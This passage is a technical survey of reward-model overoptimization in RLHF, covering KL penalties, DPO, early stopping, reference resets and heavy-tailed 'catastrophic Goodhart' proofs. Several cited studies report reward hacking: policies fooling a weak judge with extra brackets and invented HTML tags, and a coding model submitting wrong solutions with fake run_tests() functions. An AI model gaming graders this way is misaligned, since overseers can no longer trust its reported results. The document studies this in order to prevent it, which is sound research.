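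In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, larger policies peaked earlier when a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before its verdict. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion one after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies did better. The result does not directly contradict Gao's, because these peaks are measured in training steps and a larger policy may cover more KL divergence per step.

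*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the idea that policy size matters little. Its policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, answered medical questions and earned reward when a weak model judged that their answers met items on a checklist. During training, a panel of three stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly credited items, and this share grew at a similar rate for all policy sizes.

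### Why KL cannot compare methods

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect, and it also needed more to overoptimize. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-12,500 reached 8.4 nats, while PPO runs went to 150 nats and beyond.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's answers, so its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy a little at each step, building on the previous step. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

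Beirami and colleagues found that the usual formula for best-of-n's divergence overstates it, so errors in the formula can't explain why PPO diverges more. Best-of-n also gets close to the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, at least under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues' proof. Much of PPO's extra divergence must therefore come from changes that don't increase the proxy reward.

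KL divergence can grow without affecting quality. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between "big" and "large", and the trained policy always writes "large". Each choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Thirty such choices in an answer add 21 nats, more than the KL divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, though the answer is no better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats.

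A KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method optimized the policy. KL divergence still gives clean curves with peaks in consistent places within one method, but proxy reward is better for comparing methods. When Gao's team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward and later reached a higher peak.

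### What A and B might measure

Gao's team interpreted its coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the Gaussian example, where selecting for a high score partly selects for noise but true quality never falls. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer reflect quality. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but answers ten times as long might not be.

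The team interprets the amount by which A falls below the slope of the proxy reward as regressional Goodhart, and B as mostly extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, B is smaller for larger reward models because they handle unfamiliar answers better. Causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it, would look much like regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, should be absent because these models were not capable of it.

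This reading works better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the logarithmic curve, the split between A and B depends on the unit of KL divergence. Switching from nats to bits multiplies d by 1.2, and because d is inside a logarithm, the new A includes some of the old B. A would then no longer be the same for all reward-model sizes, even though the models had not changed. Because A depends on the unit in this way, it can't be a pure measure of one Goodhart effect. None of the experiments varied one effect while holding the others fixed.

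### Refreshing the reward model

If the fall comes from unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model before going on. The logarithmic curve gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. A stage covers d/k and gains (d/k) · (A − B·ln(d/k)). Adding up the k stages gives

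gold reward = d · (A − B·ln d + B·ln k)

so refreshing adds B·d·ln k. With the coefficients from the table and four stages, the gold reward at 20 nats' worth of distance would rise from 1.08 to 2.57. The A term stays the same, so refreshing should do nothing about regressional Goodhart.

The estimate assumes that A and B do not change from stage to stage and that the distances d add across stages. It must fail for large k, because ln k grows without limit and very short stages fall in the region near zero where the curve is wrong.

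Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of refreshing the reward model, using small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and ended below its starting level. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also clearly outperformed those from the first round, so having more data does not fully explain the benefit.

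Resetting the policy to its starting point at the beginning of each round gave the best results. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had been overoptimized. This is evidence against Gao's estimate, which assumes that each stage builds on the last. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wolf's rounds ran well past the peak, and the estimate is most plausible for short stages that stop before it.

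Some researchers now update the reward model during training instead of between rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it every few policy updates on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current answers. This improved results on summaries and chat. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier online methods did well at first but then collapsed. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift from fixed reward models toward training the reward model and policy together. Fresh data delays overoptimization, but frequent updates alone do not guarantee stable training.

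### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The largest gap in Gao's evidence is that the gold reward is the output of a reward model. The experiments measure what goes wrong when a small model imitates a large one, but not how the large model's scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues say this difference plausibly contains most of the difficulty. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and shared mistakes do not show up as a fall in gold reward.

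A gold model can miss obvious flaws. In one setting in Raychev and colleagues' work, 94 percent of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalize the repetition, but anyone reading a dozen of them would have noticed it.

Gao's experiments also covered only one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. The team did see similar-looking curves in a second environment, where models answer questions using web pages. The researchers advised caution in extrapolating, because the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose.

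## Why a larger penalty acts like stopping earlier

Gao's team produced its rise-and-fall curves without a KL penalty. Adding one could help by halting the policy before the gold reward falls, or by leading it to better answers, with a higher gold reward at the same distance from the reference. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty only halted the policy and did not raise the gold reward at a given distance.

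### The test

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, and repeated the run with several values of β. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, whatever the value of β. With a larger β, the divergence leveled off sooner, and so did the gold reward. The team compared this to early stopping, the practice of ending training before results on held-out data get worse.

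The reward–KL frontier is the gold reward reached at each KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty determined how far along the frontier a run went but did not raise the frontier.

At a given divergence, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones, but no measurably higher gold reward. Since U = V + X, all of the extra proxy reward was reward error, at least as measured by the gold model. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the team left it out of its other reinforcement learning experiments.

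### Where a penalized run settles

As in the Gaussian example, each extra nat of divergence adds less proxy reward than the last, and a penalized run settles where one more nat would raise proxy reward by exactly β. A run without a penalty passes through the same point and continues to higher divergence.

This explains Gao's result only if both runs have similar policies when they reach that point. In an idealized version of training, the policies are identical. Suppose each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηU), where η is a small step size, and then renormalizes. After t updates, the total factor is exp(tηU). This is exponential tilting with β = 1/(tη), so the unpenalized policy after t updates is the policy that penalized training would settle on with that β. Doubling the number of updates has the same effect as halving β.

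Real training only approximates this. If it matched exactly, penalized and unpenalized policies would have the same proxy reward at the same divergence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalized policies had higher proxy reward. One likely reason is that unpenalized training also makes changes that increase divergence without increasing reward, such as always writing "large" instead of "big", and the penalty discourages them. That would explain the higher proxy reward, but not why the gold reward did not rise with it, which Gao and colleagues do not explain.

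On the invented reinforcement learning curve from the previous section (A = 0.6, B = 0.24), gold reward peaks at a KL of 20 nats. If the proxy reward equals √KL, one more nat adds 1/(2√KL) to it. A run settles where this gain equals the penalty of β per nat, which is at 1/(4β²) nats, so β determines whether the run settles before or after the peak.

| β | Settles at (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
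|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 20 | −2.38 |

True utility does not affect where a run settles, so a run can settle before the peak, close to it or far beyond it. With β at 0.025, the penalty works as designed, but the policy ends up much worse than it started.

### The restraint inside PPO

Gao's team warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, and had seen some evidence of this. They mostly used PPO's default settings.

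The runs without an explicit KL penalty were also partly restrained, because PPO's objective includes an implicit penalty for moving far from a recent version of the policy. This implicit penalty limits how fast the policy changes and makes its divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually go. It appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did, and the team did not know why. The experiment therefore compared PPO with one penalty to PPO with two. An explicit penalty might make more difference with an algorithm that has no implicit one.

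### When the penalty is part of the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate penalty to turn off. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives

U(y) = β · ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ] + β · ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO uses the remaining term in place of a reward model's score and trains the policy until the answers people preferred have higher values than the ones they rejected. In theory, the result is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β.

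Rafailov and colleagues (2024) showed that this built-in penalty does not prevent overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. As smaller values of β let the policies move further from the reference model, their win rate against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell. This also happened within single runs. With the loosest penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing.

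Reducing β and training for longer therefore had similar effects, as the early-stopping account predicts. This is weaker evidence than Gao's, because the team did not directly compare a stopped run with a finished run at the same divergence.

The built-in penalty also constrains the policy less than the theory suggests, because the loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, with each preferred once. Any policy that gives these two answers equal probability minimizes the loss, even one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody rated. A penalty computed during training on the policy's own answers would increase with this shift.

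The IPO loss, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, ended at lower divergences than DPO for the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it hardly overoptimized.

### Compared with training that goes on too long

A penalized run can end better than an unpenalized run that continued past its peak, but no better than one that stopped at the peak. Most later studies compare penalized runs only with unpenalized runs that continued past the peak.

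*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference between training with and without a KL penalty. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger model judged its summaries against human ones. The starting policy won 25.6 percent of the time. The policy trained with the penalty won 40.2 percent of the time, at a divergence of 9.2 nats, while the one trained without it won only 7.2 percent, at 192.6 nats. The penalty prevented a collapse, but the unpenalized run must have passed through 9 nats on its way to 193, and the comparison does not include its win rate at that point.

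Xu's team then trained a more cautious reward model by repeatedly sampling 64 answers and lowering the score of the highest-scoring one, while keeping the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. With this reward model, the unpenalized policy won 40.8 percent of the time at 114 nats, and the penalized one won 36.0 percent at 11.6 nats. So a large divergence is harmful only if the reward model is wrong about the answers the policy finds there. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it.

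*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared an easily fooled reward with a reliable one on grade-school math problems. The easily fooled reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded each answer with access to the correct solution. Without a penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The reliable reward came from a program that checked the final answer and the formatting.

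In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with an obvious way to cheat. The grader accepted any solution for which a function called run_tests() finished without an error, and the model could write that function itself. Without a KL penalty, the trained model submitted a wrong solution with a fake test function 42 to 55 percent of the time, depending on which of four system prompts (standing instructions at the start of each conversation) it was given. With the penalty, it never did so, but its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's under all four prompts, so the penalty also removed most of the benefit of training.

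The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat the human ones, or of problems solved correctly. The coding figures are for the system prompt used in training.

| Task and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ordinary reward model | 25.6 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Math, weak judge, 1.5B policy | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Math, weak judge, 0.5B policy | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
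| Math, program, 1.5B policy | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Math, program, 0.5B policy | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Coding, exploitable grader | 38.0 | 45.4 | 40.7 |

The penalty helped most when the reward was easy to exploit and unpenalized training collapsed. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made no difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. Ackermann's team did not tune β for the math tasks, so a smaller value might have lowered the score less. The coding model is an intermediate case. It often cheated, but its true accuracy still rose, so this was not overoptimization in the strict sense.

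A small β may only postpone the damage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models whose reward is their own confidence in their answers. With β at 0.005, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers shrank more slowly than without a penalty, but the collapse still happened. One would expect this if the settling point lies beyond the point where the damage occurs.

A large β has the opposite problem, in that it limits all changes alike. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this with β at 1, in experiments that began at the stage of training where overoptimization appears and used the best policy so far as the reference. At the lower penalty setting, the policy kept some ways of reasoning but dropped others that would have generalized, and its performance fell. As the two-answer example showed, KL divergence penalizes dropping rare answers only slightly.

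### Compared with a well-timed stop

Ackermann's team also compared the methods while stopping every run early, according to its win rate during training. They trained the policies to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged the final answers against reference answers.

| Win rate (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
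| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The second and third rows show that the penalized policies did better than the early-stopped ones at all three sizes, by 4 to 9 points. The two rows should be about the same if the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, so this is the best evidence that the penalty can do more than stopping at the right time.

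The evidence is not conclusive. The team tried up to five values of β and kept the best, which gave the penalized method more chances to do well. Results also varied a lot when the team repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from the first fine-tuning onward. The penalized policies won 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent of the time.

The choice of algorithm may also explain part of the disagreement with Gao. Ackermann's team made only one update per batch of answers, which reduces its algorithm to a plain policy gradient. Its runs without a KL penalty therefore lacked the implicit penalty that PPO gave Gao's. No experiment here compares the two algorithms directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

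The other methods in the table give clearer evidence that true quality can depend on more than the distance covered. A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy, so the penalty then measures distance from the new reference. In theory, this should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kU/β). This gives the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/k, so k rounds at 0.3 should give the same policy as a single long run at 0.3/k.

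Ackermann's team tested this on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. After 1,200 steps, a run with β at 0.3 and resets reached roughly the same proxy reward as a run with β at 0.06 and no resets, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence than any fixed β the team tried, and raised the win rate from 62 to 78 percent. Lowering β on a schedule while keeping the original reference also helped, but less.

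The team's explanation is that resets lead to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change the proxy reward. A very high score that disappears after a slight change is more likely to be an error in the reward model. Gradient regularization favors flat solutions directly by penalizing the size of the reward's gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes with the parameters. It had the highest win rate at every size, without any KL penalty. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and the method could still lead to a solution that is flat but wrong.

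The choice of prompts on which the penalty is applied also matters. Zhao's team trained its coding model under one system prompt, but applied a KL penalty only to the answers the model gave with no system prompt. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2 percent, and accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher than before training. The ordinary penalty had eliminated cheating but barely improved accuracy. The accuracy differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they suggest that changing where the penalty applies can prevent cheating while still improving accuracy, which changing β cannot do.

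Gao's finding is therefore best read as a claim about β, the strength of the penalty. With PPO and a fixed reference policy, changing β moved the policy along the frontier but did not raise the frontier. Other ways of restraining the policy can reach a higher frontier.

### Choosing when to stop

To choose a stopping point, developers can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. They test each checkpoint on the same prompts, which were not used in training, and score the answers with a measure that the policy was not trained to maximize, such as human comparisons, a stronger judge or tests that the policy cannot rewrite. They then keep the checkpoint with the best score. Developers can choose β the same way, but each value needs its own training run, whereas a single unpenalized run supplies every possible stopping point. An advantage of using a penalty is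 that once the run settles, exactly when it ends matters less.

Training logs alone are not enough to find the peak. In the invented example, a better reward model that lowers B from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats. If the proxy reward still equals √KL, the best β falls from 0.11 to 0.07, even though the logged curves for proxy reward and divergence are the same as before.

Rafailov's experiments show the same problem. With DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy in predicting which answers people preferred had little or no relationship to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss was not a useful guide to win rate either.

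The size of the gradient is an internal signal that may give a partial warning. In Ackermann's math experiments, it rose when the policy began to fool the judge, so a sudden rise could prompt developers to inspect the answers. It can't replace an outside measure, because the team notes that gradient size could mislead if the reward model is wrong in regions where it is also flat.

Training doesn't have to stop at exactly the best point. In the invented example, the gold reward stays within 1 percent of its maximum from 16 to 25 nats. The outside measure is a bigger source of error. If it has the same flaws as the reward model, the checkpoint that scores highest on it will already be overoptimized. If its scores are noisy, the highest of many will overstate the checkpoint's quality, so the chosen checkpoint needs another evaluation on new prompts.

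No fixed number of nats can replace this procedure. Xu's unpenalized policies did well at 114 nats with the cautious reward model and very badly at 193 nats with the ordinary one. Gao's team also found that the peak moves when the size of the reward model changes.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard in RLHF. Lambert notes that many other regularizers have appeared in research on one generation of models and disappeared by the next. Use of the penalty varies more for reasoning models, which learn mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check.

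According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams left out the KL penalty when training their 2025 models, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. The *Wasserstein* paper cites another 2025 project, by Hu and colleagues, in which PPO with rule-based rewards improved reasoning without a KL penalty.

Researchers who drop the penalty argue that it restricts learning. Training on long chains of reasoning takes a model far from its starting point, so penalizing distance works against the training. It can also discourage the model from exploring new approaches. Ackermann's team adds that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. These arguments are strongest when the reward is reliable, because there is then less error for the penalty to limit.

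*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, arguing that the case for removing it often applies to base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For a model that already reasons well, staying near the reference model preserves useful behavior. The paper credits the penalty with keeping answers varied, stabilizing training and reducing overfitting to misleading rewards.

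Two studies of models that work with images also support keeping the penalty. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without it learned faster and did better on math problems with images at most stages of training, but the penalized model did better on general benchmarks. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that a small penalty (β = 0.01) gave the best overall spatial reasoning results, and that removing it noticeably hurt performance on three-dimensional tasks. The paper attributes this to more stable updates and less overoptimization, but comparing benchmark scores cannot separate their effects.

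Some recipes keep the penalty but update the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards models for reasoning briefly, which can teach them to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent such sudden shifts, it penalizes distance from a reference that it regularly replaces with the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* also resets its reference, because otherwise the penalty grows until it dominates training and the policy almost stops changing. With these resets, the penalty limits how far the policy can move from one reset to the next, but no longer limits its total movement.

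## How heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

In the experiments described so far, the damage came from policies that had moved too far from the reference, so a larger β or stopping earlier would have helped. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that optimization can also fail when the policy stays close to the reference. If extreme reward errors are common enough among the reference policy's answers, some policies get an enormous proxy reward with a KL divergence near zero, but their answers are on average no better than the reference's, and no value of β rules these policies out.

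Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because true utility ends up roughly where it started rather than far below. The proofs began as forum posts, including the technical appendix *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and the team presented the finished paper at NeurIPS in December 2024.

### Heavy and light tails

The upper tail of a distribution is its range of unusually high values. What matters here is how fast P(X > x), the probability that a reward error exceeds x, shrinks as x grows. The tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−ax), with a above zero. It is heavy if the probability falls more slowly than every such exponential. In symbols, X is heavy-tailed if

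e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

| Distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) | P(X > 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 (light) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁵¹ |
| Exponential, e^(−x) (light) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√x) (heavy) | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Power law, x⁻³ (heavy) | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the first three rows on a single scale in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The probability of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ), where θ is 2 for the normal distribution, 1 for the exponential and 0.5 for the stretched exponential. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy, and power-law tails are heavier than any on this scale.

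Heavy tails are also flat. If an error exceeds 1,000, the chance that it also exceeds 1,010 is about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and 97 percent under the power law.

### A large gain for almost no divergence

The main theorem applies to any heavy-tailed reference distribution of a single number, such as a score, with a finite mean. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is another distribution with a mean above the target and a KL divergence from the reference within the budget.

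The proof constructs such a distribution from a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. It raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, which lowers the total for all other scores to 1 − c/t. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

The mean rises by about c or more. Scores above t average more than t, so a probability of c/t on them contributes more than c to the mean. We have to subtract the probability the reference already had above t, but this correction vanishes as t grows because t · P(X > t) goes to zero for any distribution with a finite mean.

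The KL divergence has only two terms, because all the scores in a group change by the same factor:

KL = (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(X > t) ] + (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / P(X ≤ t) ]

As t grows, 1 − c/t and P(X ≤ t) both approach 1, so the second term goes to zero. The first term is less than (c/t) · ln[1/P(X > t)] because c/t is below 1. Since X is heavy-tailed, P(X > t) is eventually larger than e^(−at) for any positive a, so the logarithm is smaller than at and the first term is smaller than ac. We can choose a as close to zero as we like, so the first term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence. This holds for any c, so the mean can rise as far as we like.

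The power law from the table, P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, has a mean of 1.5. The reference gives a score above 1,000 once in a billion tries, and these scores average 1,500. If we raise their total probability to 0.01, they add 15 to the mean. This makes them 10 million times as likely, which adds 0.01 · ln(10⁷), or 0.16 nats, to the KL divergence. Lowering the other probabilities subtracts 0.01 nats, for a total of 0.15.

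The next table repeats the calculation at other thresholds, with c = 10 throughout, and compares the power law with an exponential tail.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Power law: gain in mean | Power law: KL (nats) | Exponential: gain in mean | Exponential: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

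KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer becomes. Under the power law, scores above a million are a billion times rarer than scores above a thousand, but ln[1/P(X > t)] only doubles, from 21 to 41. Because the scores are a thousand times higher, the policy can produce them a thousand times less often for the same gain, with a much smaller KL divergence. Under the exponential distribution, the logarithm equals t, so it also grows a thousandfold, and aiming for higher scores doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain.

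The gain can also grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa's team illustrates this by setting the probability above the threshold t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. With the power law and t = 10 billion, the mean rises by 150 and the divergence is 0.0000005 nats.

Light tails make this impossible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For tails like the exponential's, Mroueh shows that the gain is at most σ · √(2 · KL) + b · KL, where b is a scale that depends on the tail. Both σ and b are 1 for the exponential distribution in the table, so a gain of 10 takes at least 6.4 nats by this bound. Exponential tilting, which achieves this gain with the least divergence, takes 7.6 nats. Under a normal distribution with variance 1, the same gain takes 50 nats.

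### Why no value of β helps

As shown earlier, the highest penalized score that any policy can reach is β · ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the reference policy's answers. If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite. To see this, count only the answers that score above some x. Each of them contributes at least e^(x/β), so

Z ≥ e^(x/β) · P(U > x)

The right-hand side is the expression in the definition of a heavy tail, with a = 1/β. It grows without limit as x increases, whatever the value of β. The tilted policy therefore doesn't exist, and for every policy there is another with a higher penalized score.

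Policies can still outweigh the penalty when β is larger by moving further into the tail. With β at one million, giving scores above 10 billion a total probability of one in a billion adds 15 to the average proxy reward under the power law, while the penalty is only 0.05. Capping the KL divergence fails in the same way, because policies can reach arbitrarily high average proxy reward under any cap above zero.

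The exponential distribution is a borderline case. Its Z is finite only when β is above 1. At or below that value, the penalized score again has no maximum, because a policy can keep gaining about one unit of reward for each additional nat of KL divergence. But the divergence has to keep growing too, so a cap on it still works.

Zhang's team explains that the usual proofs of an upper limit on reward need the average of exp(aU) to be finite for at least one positive a. When U is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive a, so the formulas that limit reward at a given KL divergence no longer apply.

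### From scores to a language model

The main theorem is about changing the probabilities of scores, but a language model generates tokens. Kwa and colleagues connect the two by multiplying each complete answer's reference probability by one factor if its score is above the threshold and by another if it isn't. Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and reference distributions is the same for answers as for scores.

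A model that writes one token at a time can produce this new distribution. After any partial text, it gives each next token the probability, under the new distribution, that an answer beginning with that text continues with that token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the answer's intended probability. This works in ordinary RLHF because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. An environment that responds at random, such as a website or a market, would need a different argument.

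The resulting policy is hard to tell apart from the reference. In the example with a threshold of one million, it gives an extreme answer once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Someone who read 1,000 of its answers would have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### What happens to true utility

If the reward error X is heavy-tailed but the true utility V is light-tailed, the proxy reward U = V + X can rise without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. V can't gain much at a small divergence because it is light-tailed, so in the limit it rises no higher than its reference level. This holds even if V and X are not independent.

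For example, suppose V is normally distributed with variance 1 among the reference's answers. At a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the average of V can change by at most √(2 · 0.0003), or about 0.024, in either direction. The error has added 15 to the proxy reward, so nearly all of the apparent improvement is error, whether the extreme answers are good or bad.

This limit on the loss holds because the normal distribution has a light lower tail. If terrible answers were common enough to form a heavy lower tail, the same construction applied to that tail would give a policy that loses a great deal of true utility at almost no divergence. Similarly, if V has a heavy upper tail, there are policies with tiny divergence and enormous true utility. KL divergence puts no useful limit on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity, so we can't tell from it which of these policies we will get.

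### When the errors are light-tailed and independent

When errors are independent and light-tailed, the opposite happens, and true utility rises without limit as β goes to zero if V has no maximum. The earlier Gaussian example illustrated this result, which Kwa and colleagues prove. However, the last step of their printed proof assumes what it needs to show, that the limit is infinite. The tilting formula gives a shorter argument.

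As in that example, tilting acts on V and X separately, so the distribution of V under the optimal policy is the same as if training had maximized V directly with the same β. Tilting the error X only adds to the KL divergence.

It remains to show that the average of V rises without limit as β goes to zero. For any level m, tilting multiplies the odds of an answer with V above m + 1, relative to one with V below m, by at least e^(1/β). This factor goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so almost all of the probability ends up on answers with V of at least m. Tilting can only raise the average of V among the remaining answers, so the overall average ends up at m or higher, however large m is.

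This argument requires Z to be finite at every β, since otherwise the tilted policy doesn't exist. That holds for normal distributions and for errors with an upper limit, but not for all light-tailed errors. If X is exponential with P(X > x) = e^(−x), there is no optimal policy once β is 1 or less, so we can't let β go to zero. If V is normal with variance 1, it gains 1/β from tilting, which is less than 1 whenever an optimal policy exists. The theorem therefore requires tails lighter than every exponential, which is stricter than the usual meaning of "light-tailed".

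### Selecting answers above a threshold

The 2023 forum posts started with a simpler model of optimization without a KL penalty. In this model, we draw answers from the reference policy, keep only those with a proxy reward above t, and measure how their average true utility changes as t rises. The result again depends on the tails, but here both the good and the bad result require V and X to be independent.

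With heavy-tailed errors, the average true utility of the selected answers returns to the reference average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* and the later paper prove this under two main conditions. The first is that the error X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high value about twice as often as a single error does, so a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error. The second is that the tail of the true utility V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. V must also have a finite mean.

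This happens because the probability of an error falls very slowly far out in a heavy tail. Suppose the error X follows the power law and the threshold is 1,000. An answer with a true utility V of 0 passes if its error exceeds 1,000. An answer with a true utility of 5 passes if its error exceeds 995, which is only 1.5 percent more likely. Answers could also pass because V itself is near 1,000, or because V and X are both in the hundreds, but these cases are less likely than a large error alone. The selected answers are therefore barely better than average.

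If errors follow a standard normal distribution, a good answer is much more likely to pass a high threshold. At a threshold of 10, an answer with a true utility of 0 needs an error above 10, while an answer with a true utility of 5 needs an error above 5, which is about 40 million billion times as likely. Kwa's team proves that the average true utility of answers above a threshold t rises without limit as t grows, provided that true utility V has no upper limit and that P(X > t + 1) becomes negligible compared with P(X > t), where X is the error.

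Exponential errors again fall between the two cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponential error. Stricter selection helps at first, but beyond a certain threshold it makes no difference. Raising the threshold further lowers every answer's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad answers stays the same. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal value levels off at about 0.9 once only the top 10 percent of answers pass. If the average error is 1, it levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the unselected average of 0.5.

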